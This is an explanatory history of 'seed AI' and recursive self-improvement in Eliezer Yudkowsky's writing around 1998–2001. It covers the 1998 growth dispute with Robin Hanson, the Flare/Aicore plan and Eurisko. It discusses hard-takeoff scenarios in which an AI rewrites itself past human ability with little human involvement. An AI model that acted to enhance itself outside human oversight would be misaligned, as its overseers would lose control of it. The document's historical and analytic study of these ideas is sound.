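# Seed AI and recursive self-modification in Singularity Institute writing around 2001

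## What a seed AI was, who proposed it, and how its claims can be judged

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that starts out less able than a person, understands its own code, rewrites that code to become more able, and uses each gain in ability to make the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, published the term in 1998 and developed the idea over the next four years, from July 2000 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he co-founded. "Singularity" meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which the Institute intended to bring about by building a seed AI.

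Yudkowsky expected such a program to improve quickly until it far surpassed human ability. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) gives the main reasons: an AI could improve itself, people or the AI could add computing hardware, and transistors run at a faster clock speed than neurons. He argued for some of these reasons at length and barely defended others, so the claims in the early texts are worth judging one by one, even though he later disowned those texts.

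### The definition, and a program that falls short of it

Yudkowsky (1999) gave the plainest definition of a seed AI in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message of November 1999. He described an AI that understands its own source code (the program text that a programmer writes) and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, meaning the overall arrangement of its parts. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the intelligence it has gained to redesign itself again, and so on. Yudkowsky wrote that the process would stop when the AI either reached the limits of the available hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, which he expected to supply "rapid infrastructure".

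Five weeks later, Yudkowsky (2000) added in *The Plan to Singularity* that the program would be "initially dumber than human". It was a "seed" in the sense that the programmers would only have to write something that could grow into a superhuman mind.

This definition combines an ability to understand and rewrite one's own code with a forecast that using this ability repeatedly leads to great intelligence. A program might have the ability and still stall after three rounds because it found less to improve each time. This report therefore distinguishes self-modification from recursive self-improvement. Self-modification is any change a program makes to its own code, knowledge or structure, whether or not it becomes more able. Recursive self-improvement, which the texts of 2001 also call "recursive self-enhancement", is self-modification in which each gain in ability helps to produce the next.

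Self-modification by itself is easy. For example, a programmer could give a program that sorts lists of names two routines. Insertion sort puts each name into place by comparing it with the names already sorted, while merge sort sorts small groups and then merges them. The program times both routines on a list of 10,000 names. Merge sort is much faster because it needs only about 120,000 comparisons, while insertion sort needs about 25 million on average. The program then edits its own source file to call merge sort instead of insertion sort, and after restarting it sorts names much faster than before.

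However, the improvement stops there. The program has only chosen the better of two routines that a person wrote, and sorting faster has not made it better at finding ways to sort.

Suppose the programmer supplies a thousand routines, and the program uses its own sorting routine to rank their test results. A gain in sorting then speeds up the search for further gains. But this feedback soon runs out. If sorting takes up a tenth of the search time, even instantaneous sorting would make the search only about 11 percent faster, because the other nine tenths would take as long as before. To get further, the program would have to invent routines that nobody had supplied and improve the part of itself that does the inventing.

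Yudkowsky made much the same distinction. In September 1999 a correspondent remarked that anyone who had written a program that could understand and improve itself in a novel and open-ended way had already solved the interesting part. *Re: Singularity?* (Yudkowsky 1999) agreed that this was "the entire problem of seed AI". The program had to represent, notice, understand and improve both its local pieces of code and its global design, without a fixed end. The sorting program, by contrast, improves one local piece from a closed list.

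Most of the difficulty is in the word "understand", and Rob Harris, a reader of the November 1999 message, immediately asked what it meant. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, replied with a link to a section of his 1998 design titled "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing". Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, guessed that 80 percent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 percent into making that intelligence self-improving and 10 percent into making it "Friendly", his word for benevolent towards people. On that estimate, adding self-improvement would take fairly little effort, but someone would first have to work out how to build a general intelligence.

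The community site LessWrong, which also credits Yudkowsky with the term, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". This later usage is slightly stricter than the Institute's own plan, which involved humans at the start. In an April 2001 statement, published in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the Institute gave its long-term purpose as "designing, developing, and teaching" the seed AI. The AI would improve itself without significant human help only in what Yudkowsky came to call a hard takeoff.

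### Good and Vinge

The idea that machines might design better machines was by then more than thirty years old. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, in a passage that Vinge (1993) reprinted in *Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. In this passage he did not estimate how much better each machine would be than the one before, or how long each step would take.

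Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the expected event its name, the Singularity. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said it would surprise him if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He compared the speed of the change that would follow with evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and he argued that a machine that ran such trials faster still would open a comparable gap. He also distinguished a faster mind from a better one, and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

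Both arguments concern a machine that is already past human level. Yudkowsky's seed begins below it, which makes the task harder in one respect, because the program has to improve on the work of people who program better than it does. Yudkowsky (1998) credited a challenge by the philosopher Max More with prompting the whole of *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, which set out his first design. More had challenged Vinge's inference that if people could make a machine equal to a human, more intelligent ones would almost certainly follow shortly.

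### The Institute and its readers

Yudkowsky was 18 when he announced that first design and 20 when the Institute was founded. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he incorporated it with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) on 27 July 2000. The Institute's stated purpose on its tax form was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the name most people now know it by.

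The founders meant the statement of purpose literally. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a fellow member of a mailing list, asked whether the Institute would do research on the coming Singularity or "exercise a belief system". *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (Atkins, 2000) quotes Yudkowsky's answer: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that analysis had already shown this course to be significantly more promising than any other. The texts on seed AI therefore served both as engineering plans and as a case for supporting the Institute, which could take tax-deductible donations from April 2001.

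Few people followed the discussion. Much of it took place on the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, which had 328 subscribers in March 2000 according to the subject line of a thread from that month (Stross 2000, *Re: META: 328 subscribers*). The other forum was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a moderated list that began in February 2000. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics.

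This readership probably affected what Yudkowsky thought he had to argue. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he assumed that readers knew what a Singularity was and why it was desirable. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) likewise wrote for people who knew the issues well enough to have taken a position. These readers did not need persuading that minds could run on computers. Some, including More and Harris, challenged him on the growth claims, and several of his clearest statements are replies to such challenges.

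### The main texts

Five documents carry most of the argument.

- *Coding a Transhuman AI* is the original design for a self-improving mind. Yudkowsky announced a draft, about half complete, on 7 September 1998. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, released the second version on 18 May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."
- *The Plan to Singularity* is a strategy for getting a seed AI built, with a target date of 2010. Yudkowsky told one mailing list about it in September 1999, under an earlier title, and published version 1.0 on 1 January 2000. The founding of the Institute that July made much of it obsolete.
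- *General Intelligence and Seed AI* is the Institute's main account of the design in 2001. It was available by 15 June, when Yudkowsky cited it as the background theory for *Creating Friendly AI*. The commonly given date of May 2001 fits with this, though no dated announcement confirms it.
- *Creating Friendly AI* is a near-book-length study of how to give a self-modifying AI benevolent goals and keep them in place as it changes. Version 0.9 came out on 18 April 2001 and version 1.0 on 15 June.
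- *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* is a more academic theory of mind, meant as a chapter for a book on general AI. In it Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A draft circulated in April 2002. Its last part deals with the advantages an AI might have over people, recursive self-improvement among them.

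*Creating Friendly AI* survives in full in an edition that MIRI reissued. *The Plan to Singularity* survives on a mirror site, and *Levels of Organization* in an archived copy from the Institute's own pages. Part of the evidence for *Coding a Transhuman AI* and *General Intelligence and Seed AI* comes from related texts. The 1998 announcement preserves the table of contents of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and Yudkowsky based *Singularity Analysis* on the same draft. For *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, there are works that cite it and mailing-list posts such as *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which sets out the first steps towards building the system. Where a point rests only on this indirect evidence, an argument that seems to be missing may have been in a chapter that the evidence does not cover.

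### Four grades of support

Saying that Yudkowsky "argued" for rapid growth can mean too many different things, so this reference uses four grades to distinguish them. The grades are its own standard, and neither Yudkowsky nor his critics used them. The examples are invented, and all concern an engineer's claim that the sorting program will finish sooner after it rewrites itself.

- *Asserted.* The engineer states that the program will finish sooner and gives no reason.
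- *Argued by analogy.* The engineer points out that a post-office clerk who learns a better way to sort letters goes home earlier, and expects the same of the program. How far this persuades depends on how closely a program resembles a clerk.
- *Argued from a mechanism.* The engineer counts the comparisons, 25 million against 120,000, and concludes that the program will finish sooner. A reader can check the count and can also find the assumption underneath it, namely that comparisons take up most of the running time.
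- *Measured.* The engineer runs both versions on a thousand lists and reports that the average time fell from 90 milliseconds to 2.

A grade applies to a claim as stated in a particular text. If Yudkowsky were to assert something in 1998 and supply a mechanism for it in 2001, and another author were to measure it twenty years later, the later work would not change the claim's grade in the earlier texts. A claim with a low grade can still be true, as it was when the engineer merely asserted the speed-up. A measurement supports only claims about what was measured, so timing how fast a program sorts a thousand lists doesn't show how fast a program could redesign a mind.

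Good argued from a mechanism, very briefly, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This follows from his definition of such a machine and the observation that design is intellectual work. He only asserted that the result would be an explosion rather than a series of ever smaller improvements like those of the sorting program. Vinge did give a reason for expecting great speed, which he called "the best analogy I see". So when Yudkowsky began his own design in 1998, he had a mechanism for how machines could start to out-design people and an analogy for how fast improvement would follow.

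## 1998: the first design and the dispute with Robin Hanson over its growth

When Yudkowsky announced the half-finished *Coding a Transhuman AI* on 7 September 1998, he offered several alternative titles, including "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". "Power" was a word from Vinge's fiction for a superhuman being.

Yudkowsky released the design early for use in a debate about Vinge's ideas organised by Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Vinge responded to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list. An hour after announcing the design, Yudkowsky posted *Singularity Analysis*, which used it to answer several of the commentators.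 His dispute with Hanson over how a seed AI would grow started from that essay.

### What the draft proposed to build

Yudkowsky wanted to assemble a mind from "domdules", short for domain modules, each handling one kind of subject matter. A shared model of the world would connect them. Other parts would deal with symbols, memory, causes, goals and the program's awareness of its own thinking.

Yudkowsky used human vision as his example of a domdule. The neuroscientist David Marr had described vision as a series of steps that extract increasingly high-level features from an image, from points of light up to solid objects. In June 1999 Yudkowsky told a reader that Marr had already invented the idea of domdules, and that a seed AI needed the same kind of feature extraction for program code. He called this sense for code a "codic cortex". He compared human programmers, who lack one, to people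 learning geometry without a visual cortex. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive code directly and find errors very easily.

He also expected a large benefit, "the AI Advantage", from joining human-style conscious thought to fast mechanical computation. His example was a combination of Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, and the computer Deep Blue. When this Kasparov wondered how to get his queen to a certain square, he would run through a million moves in the background in a fraction of a second. On this view, an AI with every human ability would already be well past human level. Nobody had built such a combination, so the example illustrates the claim but doesn't test it.

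In this scheme, a program enhances itself when the intelligence that does the improving is also what improves. A program that only makes its existing routines faster or smaller is optimizing. The human brain does not enhance itself in this sense, because the process that genes set up to wire it works at a far lower level than conscious thought, so a cleverer person does not wire a better brain. "Self-enhancement" in the 1998 texts is close to what the Institute later called "recursive self-enhancement".

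### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky described the growth of a seed AI in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is raw computing capacity. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both, and a more intelligent program can increase its efficiency by writing better code for itself.

He treated power as fixed in the short term, which leaves a loop in which a gain in intelligence allows a gain in efficiency, which produces a further gain in intelligence. If the gains in efficiency become very small, the AI has "bottlenecked". If each gain in intelligence leads to another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going, the AI has reached what he called the Transcend Point. He placed a Singularity Point further up, where the AI can also increase its own power by inventing better hardware.

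He guessed that the main bottleneck would be architecture. The AI could only tune its existing abilities until it understood its own overall design, after which it could write new ones. He cited as a precedent Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for improving its own rules of thumb, which could not program new domains for itself. He thought that once past this bottleneck, the AI would "snap" upwards from somewhere below human level, quickly pass human level, and stop only when it was intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. He wrote that it was "just a guess" that this would be the last bottleneck.

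This forecast depended heavily on computing power, and Yudkowsky considered two cases. In the first, people might write the seed AI so clumsily that it needed a hundred times the power of a human brain. If it then rewrote itself to be as efficient as a brain, it could do its old thinking on 1 percent of the machine and use the other 99 percent to become more intelligent. This is an early version of the argument from hardware overhang, a later name for existing computing power that a new AI could use at once. In the second case, human programmers might be more efficient than the process that wires the brain. The AI might then reach human ability on a tenth of a brain's power, have no computing power to spare, and stay at that level for years. He put this delay at ten years at most but did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

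Max More's challenge concerned this step from human level upwards. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, opened a thread on the list by quoting the challenge and called it the best objection anyone had raised. He strengthened it by noting that all people have roughly the same intelligence and suggesting that minds of every kind might get stuck there. He answered that if there was a bottleneck, it lay in the low-level process that wires the brain, which an AI would not depend on. He did not regard this answer as decisive, and *Singularity Analysis* says both that More could be right and that he could be wrong.

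### The exchange of 8 September

In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson noted that he and More had both objected to Vinge's timing, and that admitting the change might be slower was no substitute for analysing why it should be fast. On 8 September he also demanded an analysis from Yudkowsky, who had just written that nobody could draw conclusions about a seed AI from the human brain. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) asked where Yudkowsky's conclusions came from, if not from other cases in which intelligence had grown.

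Hanson thought that human history was such a case, and he drew three lessons from it. First, a smarter creature can carry out any given improvement more easily, but it tries the easiest and most rewarding ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. Second, growth is social, since the whole world economy improves together and no single creature improves alone. Third, large and easy improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from many small ones. He added that people who wrote AI programs had learned similar lessons. He granted that an AI could change parts of its own design more easily than a person can, but said that people too had slowly gathered ways of changing themselves and their societies. He therefore asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of large and easy improvements.

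Yudkowsky replied about an hour later. He argued that a seed AI would improve in sharp jumps separated by stalls, and would improve slowly only when people intervened or added computing power. He reasoned that each gain in intelligence either yields enough efficiency to keep the self-improvement going "or it doesn't", so progress is either easy or very hard. He thought existing AI programs already behaved this way.

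He rejected the comparison with human history because people and a seed AI are improved in structurally different ways. Evolution improves people, which he wrote as "A" being optimized by "B". Even if people took control of their own genes, this would be "A" optimized by "B" optimized by "A". A seed AI is "C" optimized by "C", and he expected it to grow very differently.

Two days later Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, pointed out that culture does not fit this scheme, because cultures can change themselves by changing what adults teach the young, which makes them fully "self-enhancing". Yudkowsky replied that evolution had raised human intelligence, and intelligence had then raised culture and population, but intelligence had never raised itself. This answer works only if intelligence means innate brainpower. Hanson had started with a broader definition that included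 what people know and can do, and had added that measured individual intelligence was rising too.

Yudkowsky wrote on 8 September that he was not certain of his argument, and he described the position of the first bottleneck as guesswork. He claimed only to have offered a model that critics could examine, which he considered better than an exchange of "does" and "does not".

### Modern humans and the record of AI

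Yudkowsky used two analogies in the same message, although he said that this was no time for reasoning by analogy. The first was the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, which he called "a very sharp event". He connected it with punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. The second was the history of AI, where he saw a few great successes among many failures. He named the speech-recognition system Hearsay II, Marr's account of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and Eurisko. He reasoned that evolution and AI research had both moved in jumps without any self-enhancing loop, and that feedback makes even smooth curves sharp, so a system with feedback should jump even more sharply.

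Hanson disputed both examples. He argued that the rise of modern humans was "short" only compared with a million years, and that it had changed how fast the population could grow without suddenly changing its size. The number of Cro-Magnons did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. If history was a guide, it suggested faster growth in future, which was far from gods appearing within weeks.

Hanson argued that if a half-dozen great insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI programming as an expert. He considered this plainly untrue and concluded that the small insights that take years to accumulate must matter a lot. Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge.

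Yudkowsky described each of his five insights in about a sentence. He argued that one big insight can still take years to understand, as general relativity does. He also argued that Lenat was wrong, because Cyc, Lenat's later project to collect common-sense knowledge, had failed its major goals. Finally, he cited a press summary of the biologist H. Allen Orr's work on the mutations that produce adaptation. According to the summary, a few mutations have large effects, and the number of mutations rises rapidly as the effects get smaller. This pattern supports Hanson's position about as well as it supports Yudkowsky's.

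On 17 September Hanson listed the growth of the biosphere, economies, cities, science, computer hardware and learning programs, among others, and asked which of these comparisons Yudkowsky would accept and, if none was relevant, what evidence could support the theory. "None, of course", Yudkowsky answered. He now dismissed analogies in favour of the Singularity as well as those against it, including the one with the Cro-Magnons, which left his case for rapid growth resting on the model. He said that his theory had advanced far enough "to disprove, but not to prove", and that the valid reasons for his forecast were accessible only to people with technical knowledge.

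### Why should the gains keep coming?

Hanson and Yudkowsky began discussing the model itself in the last week of September. Yudkowsky explained that, with computing power held constant, the AI's course depends on whether it can optimize itself enough to become more intelligent, and whether that added intelligence makes it better at optimizing. He presumed that the gains would add up to a finite total, which would mean a bottleneck if it was small and a breakthrough if it was large.

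Hanson, who had read the entire draft, translated this into symbols. *P* is power, *O* is optimization (the speed and size of the code) and *I* is intelligence. A function *C*(*P*, *O*, *I*) gives the rate at which an AI in that state can increase its intelligence if it works on nothing else. Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, accepted the translation, treated *C* as the size of one step, and defined the series of gains as follows:

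- first gain = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I*)
- second gain = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I* + first gain)
- third gain = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I* + first gain + second gain), and so on.

Growth then depends on the shape of *C*. Hanson observed, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted and answered, that if *C* is concave in *I*, so that each extra unit of intelligence helps less than the one before, growth is slower than exponential. If *C* is convex, so that each unit helps more, growth is faster than exponential, though it may still be very slow for a long time. Hanson asked why a strongly convex *C* was more realistic. He had expected an argument that a breakthrough was plausible, but so far he had seen only an argument that it was possible.

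Yudkowsky answered that nobody can keep applying the same optimization trick, so after a small gain the next is likely to be zero. A big gain, he wrote, frees enough computing power for the AI to redesign itself in a major way, which is likely to bring another big gain. He also argued that computers differ so much from brains in speed that a run of improvements would probably finish within hours or drag on for centuries, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if people watching saw steady progress. This is a real argument from a mechanism, but it shows only that progress might look abrupt, not that the run would end far above human ability.

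Yudkowsky's most general answer was that, for any reasonable function *f*, the equation *y*′ = *f*(*y*) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". In such an equation, a quantity grows at a rate that depends on its own size. His claim is false as stated, because *y*′ = *y* has this form and gives exponential growth at a constant percentage rate, like money at compound interest. He used that equation in his next paragraph to describe ordinary technological progress. He had also told Hanson on 10 September that he would bet all his possessions against a seed AI following an equation of this kind.

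Hanson then proposed his own model, in which the AI keeps a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10 percent better. As the AI improves, it tests and carries out any one idea faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it has to go through more and more of them to find one that works, and each takes more effort. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than its problems get harder.

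Yudkowsky replied, "Now *that's* the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" and accepted it for an AI at a fixed level of intelligence. He was interested in how an AI moved between levels, which he compared to climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. A climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries will probably hang there until a person gives a boost. He added that human science moves steadily because it mixes many ordinary minds with a few geniuses, whereas an AI is more like a world in which every physicist is Newton and nothing further happens until they all become Einstein. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but it is as much a reason to expect long stalls as long climbs.

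Hanson answered that people also try the best ideas first when they redesign an architecture. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would draw up a new list of ideas each time its intelligence jumped, and that an AI that could not do so had bottlenecked. On 28 September, Hanson granted the new lists but said that many familiar kinds of growth had them too, and that they had rarely made growth faster than exponential. By then he thought they were "going in circles". The two returned to the subject in a much longer debate in 2008.

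### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation, which neither man used, makes their disagreement easier to see. Let each gain in ability be *k* times the one before.

| Value of *k* | Total, in multiples of the first gain | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every round | 2 | Gains soon fade |
| 0.9 every round | 10 | Gains fade slowly |
| 1 or more every round | No limit | Gains never stop |
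| 1.2 at first, then 0.1 lower each round | About 8.35 | A burst, then a halt |
| 1.3 at first, then 0.1 lower each round | About 11.86 | A longer burst, then a halt |

When *k* starts at 1.2, the second gain is 1.2 times the first and the third is 1.32 times the first. The fourth equals the third because *k* has fallen to 1. The gains then shrink, and they stop after the thirteenth.

The table supports Yudkowsky in one respect, since ordinary assumptions produce a burst followed by a halt. Small differences in *k* can also decide the outcome. If the first gain covers a tenth of the distance from the seed to human ability, an AI whose *k* starts at 1.2 stops short of human level, while one that starts at 1.3 passes it. But using up the easy ideas first, as Hanson described, would make *k* fall, and a falling *k* stops even a process that could sustain itself at the beginning. Yudkowsky expected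 a finite total, so he too needed *k* to drop below 1 eventually, but he had to show that this would happen only far above human level.

*k* also doesn't determine speed, because a round can take any length of time. If *k* stays at 1.02 and each round takes a year, the gains continue forever but take 35 years to double. Hanson's list of ideas shows how the length of a round might change. Suppose each success makes the AI work 10 percent faster. If the next success takes 10 percent more work, every round lasts equally long and growth is exponential. If it takes 20 percent more work, the rounds get longer and growth slows. If it takes only 5 percent more, the rounds shorten so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many fit into 22 times the length of the first.

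Neither man had evidence for any of these numbers. Hanson had the record of economies and computer hardware, but the dispute was over whether a seed AI would resemble them. Nobody had built Yudkowsky's design. On the grades set out above, he argued from a mechanism that growth could come in jumps and stalls, though the mechanism also allows slow and steady growth. He only asserted that a jump would carry the AI far past human ability, and on 10 September he had put the words "Begin guesses" before that part of the forecast.

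### Brown's proposal for a tool

Later in 1998 Billy Brown, another correspondent, asked why anyone should build the self-rewriting program that Hanson and Yudkowsky had discussed. He wrote that creating a sentient, self-enhancing being was extremely dangerous and required solving the hard problem of sentience with merely human minds. He proposed keeping most of Yudkowsky's design but giving the program a single goal, having it stop once it reached that goal, and leaving out full self-awareness. It could write and modify other programs but not its own running code. Brown expected this tool to improve less steeply, but he thought people could build it much sooner and use it for many of the same purposes, such as enhancing human intelligence and writing better AIs.

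Yudkowsky replied that somebody would build a seed AI eventually, so the safety questions were when and by whom. He also doubted that the omissions would work, because a program whose modules can examine one another already examines itself to some extent, and its programmers might create self-awareness without noticing. He thought a program that could not watch and adjust its own methods would be of little use, and that Eurisko would have collapsed if Lenat had removed that ability. Brown had not ruled out improvement altogether, however. If the tool could write better AIs, people could install and run them, and the loop would continue with a human decision in every round.

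## 1999 to 2000: the plan from a self-optimizing compiler to a self-rewriting mind

Brown's tool would have kept a person in every round of improvement. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, from January 2000, also relied on people for most of the process, but because Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He proposed releasing AI software as open source, so that anyone could use and change its code, and letting an industry grow around it. Programmers worldwide would write and improve the parts, and a research team would finally build a seed AI from them.

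He worked out the route backwards from his 1998 design. On 28 April 1999 he noted that he might be able to map the whole path, from a new programming language through a self-optimizing compiler to Elisson, his name for the seed AI in the 1998 design.

### Flare and Aicore

The new language was Flare. Its programs, its data and the record of a program's state as it ran would all be written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with a tag. Programmers can easily add new tags to XML, so a Flare program could include notes about itself. For instance, a programmer could mark a line as the one that calculates sales tax, and another program could read that note. Yudkowsky called such a language "annotative". He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for describing software that did not exist.

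Aicore was to be the shared framework for AI programs. It used the domain modules, or domdules, of the 1998 design, each of which was to let the AI represent, notice, understand and invent things in one subject. In a program that analyses a company's cash flow, the AI would represent payments and dates as data, notice simple facts such as a late payment, understand how these facts bear on a goal such as avoiding an overdraft, and invent a payment schedule that meets the goal. The company's programmer would write only the cash-flow module, because Aicore would supply the general reasoning.

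Yudkowsky wanted Aicore's first applications to work on program code. An AI that found errors and simplified maintenance would save businesses money, giving them a reason to adopt and improve Aicore. It would also be a step towards an AI that could work on its own code. The first version, Aicore One, could not yet do that. People would write its modules by hand, and it could not change its own architecture or learn a new subject independently.

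### The ten later steps

Once Aicore One and a full version of Flare existed, Yudkowsky expected development to go through the following steps.

| Step | What was to change in the program | Who was to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Flare Two | Aicore becomes part of the language, and the AI can use existing software libraries | Programmers label the libraries' functions and teach the AI what they are for |
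| Aicore Two | The most useful modules become standard | The core developers, drawing on the industry's modules |
| Planetary AI Pool | Programs exchange rules of thumb and other content | AIs on users' computers |
| Scalable software | Programs give better results on faster machines | Application programmers |
| Self-optimizing compiler | The AI can read, translate and speed up any code, including its own | Volunteers write modules for code, then the AI translates |
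| Adaptive hardware utilization | Programs make full use of chips with thousands of processors | The AI adapts the programs, and chipmakers build the chips |
| Aicore Three | Modules learn to work together | People label the parts, and the AI learns the links |
| Ubiquitous AI | Plain-language instructions replace most programming | Users say what they want, and AIs write the programs |
| Elisson | The AI understands and redesigns its whole mind | A research team of exceptional ability |
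| Transcendence | The AI passes human intelligence | Elisson, on hardware that the Institute finds |

Yudkowsky did not consider every step essential. He thought the project could do without ubiquitous AI, and he did not count on the new chips arriving in time.

The Planetary AI Pool was a way for programs to share small improvements. A word processor might offer to date entries for a user who wrote them regularly, and other word processors could download that rule and try it. The Pool would put a great deal of computing power into adjusting bits of code, but Yudkowsky noted that as a whole it would be no more intelligent than a single machine could be. He also worried that the programs might collect all the easy gains in the first two days and then find nothing interesting. Hanson had similarly warned in 1998 that an AI would use up its best ideas first.

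### Why a self-optimizing compiler gains only once

A compiler translates programmers' code into machine code that a processor can run. Yudkowsky credited the idea of a self-optimizing compiler to Dan Clemmensen, another writer on the Singularity. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI would translate in both directions, from Flare into fast machine code and from machine code back into readable Flare. The AI could then read and optimize every part of its own program.

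Suppose programmers write a compiler that makes any program run twice as fast, and they build it with an ordinary compiler. This first copy takes 60 minutes to translate its own source code, producing a second copy that can do the same work in 30 minutes. When the second copy translates that source code again, it produces a third copy identical to itself, because the first and second copies applied the same rules to the same text. Every later copy also needs 30 minutes.

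The compiler now works faster, but the code it produces is no better than before, because its quality depends on the optimizations that people wrote into the compiler, and running them faster does not add new ones. If every round did halve the time, the rounds would take 60, 30, 15, 7.5 minutes and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into two hours.

A compiler that searches for better code could gain a little more. Suppose it spends an hour trying every sequence of instructions up to a certain length, and each extra instruction multiplies the number of sequences by ten. At twice the speed, it could try twice as many sequences in the hour, but it would have to be ten times faster to cover sequences one instruction longer.

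Under Yudkowsky's plan, volunteers would have spent years adding knowledge about programs to the compiler. Because this knowledge would have come from people, the compiler would, in the terms he had used in 1998, optimize itself without enhancing itself.

### The missing "spark of creativity"

Yudkowsky discussed this problem under Aicore Three, where the program was to become much more circular. Until then, a person who wanted two modules to work together would have had to connect them. Now the AI would compare the labels on their parts and learn which ones belonged together. Programmers would also document Aicore's code in a form the AI could use, so that it could improve the code or replace it with its own version.

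He wrote that all this was "necessary, but not sufficient", even with the Pool running. Circularity would provide the raw material, but the process also needed "a fundamental spark of creativity, of smartness" to start. He expected Aicore Three to produce a superbly optimized design, perhaps with some interesting new tricks, rather than a wholly new design with a new purpose. It might be very good at coding and still be unable to do scientific research.

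The next essential step was Elisson, in which the researchers would explain every part of the AI to it, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the architecture. They would give it the goal of "better thinking", which Yudkowsky defined as representing, predicting and manipulating reality better. They would also give it the ability to judge designs for a mind by that goal. Then, he wrote, "We will add the spark of creativity". He did not say what the spark would consist of or how to program it.

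He did give one reason for thinking that invention would follow from self-understanding. A program can in theory find new designs by searching through all possible ones, so he argued that a self-modifying mind that understands how searches work should be able to innovate in practice. But searching every possibility is impractical even for a small design. A design with only 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10<sup>30</sup> versions, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. A useful search has to skip almost all of them, and a program can understand how searches work in general without knowing which ones to skip.

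Yudkowsky also considered brute force as an emergency measure in case nanotechnology came first and supplied enormously powerful computers. A seed AI might then make up for its lack of intelligence by searching much more widely. He said that whether this could reach human ability was too deep a question to discuss there, but he thought human evolution made the attempt worthwhile.

The final step begins, "And then, at some point, the Elisson project succeeds." The team would see flashes of intelligence and, if necessary, rent a supercomputer. Yudkowsky still expected the AI to pass human level quickly. He relied on his 1998 growth model and on the rise of modern humans, an analogy he had dismissed in that year's debate. Both arguments concern an AI that can already invent new designs for itself. So he only asserted that researchers could give it this ability, and the rest of the forecast depended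 on that claim.

### What Eurisko had done

Yudkowsky did have a precedent in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI or of any AI. Lenat's earlier program AM had explored elementary mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb about what was worth trying. Lenat and John Seely Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was apparently limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Eurisko could explore heuristics too. It stored them in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another.

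Eurisko became known for a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program prepared. Eurisko designed two fleets and simulated a battle between them, which took 2 to 30 minutes. It then compared the winning fleet with the losing one and proposed several rules that might explain the difference. It checked these rules against earlier battles, or new ones if necessary, and used the rules that passed to guide its next designs.

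Most players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5, but after a few more exchanges the enemy had none left. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a new design won in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules.

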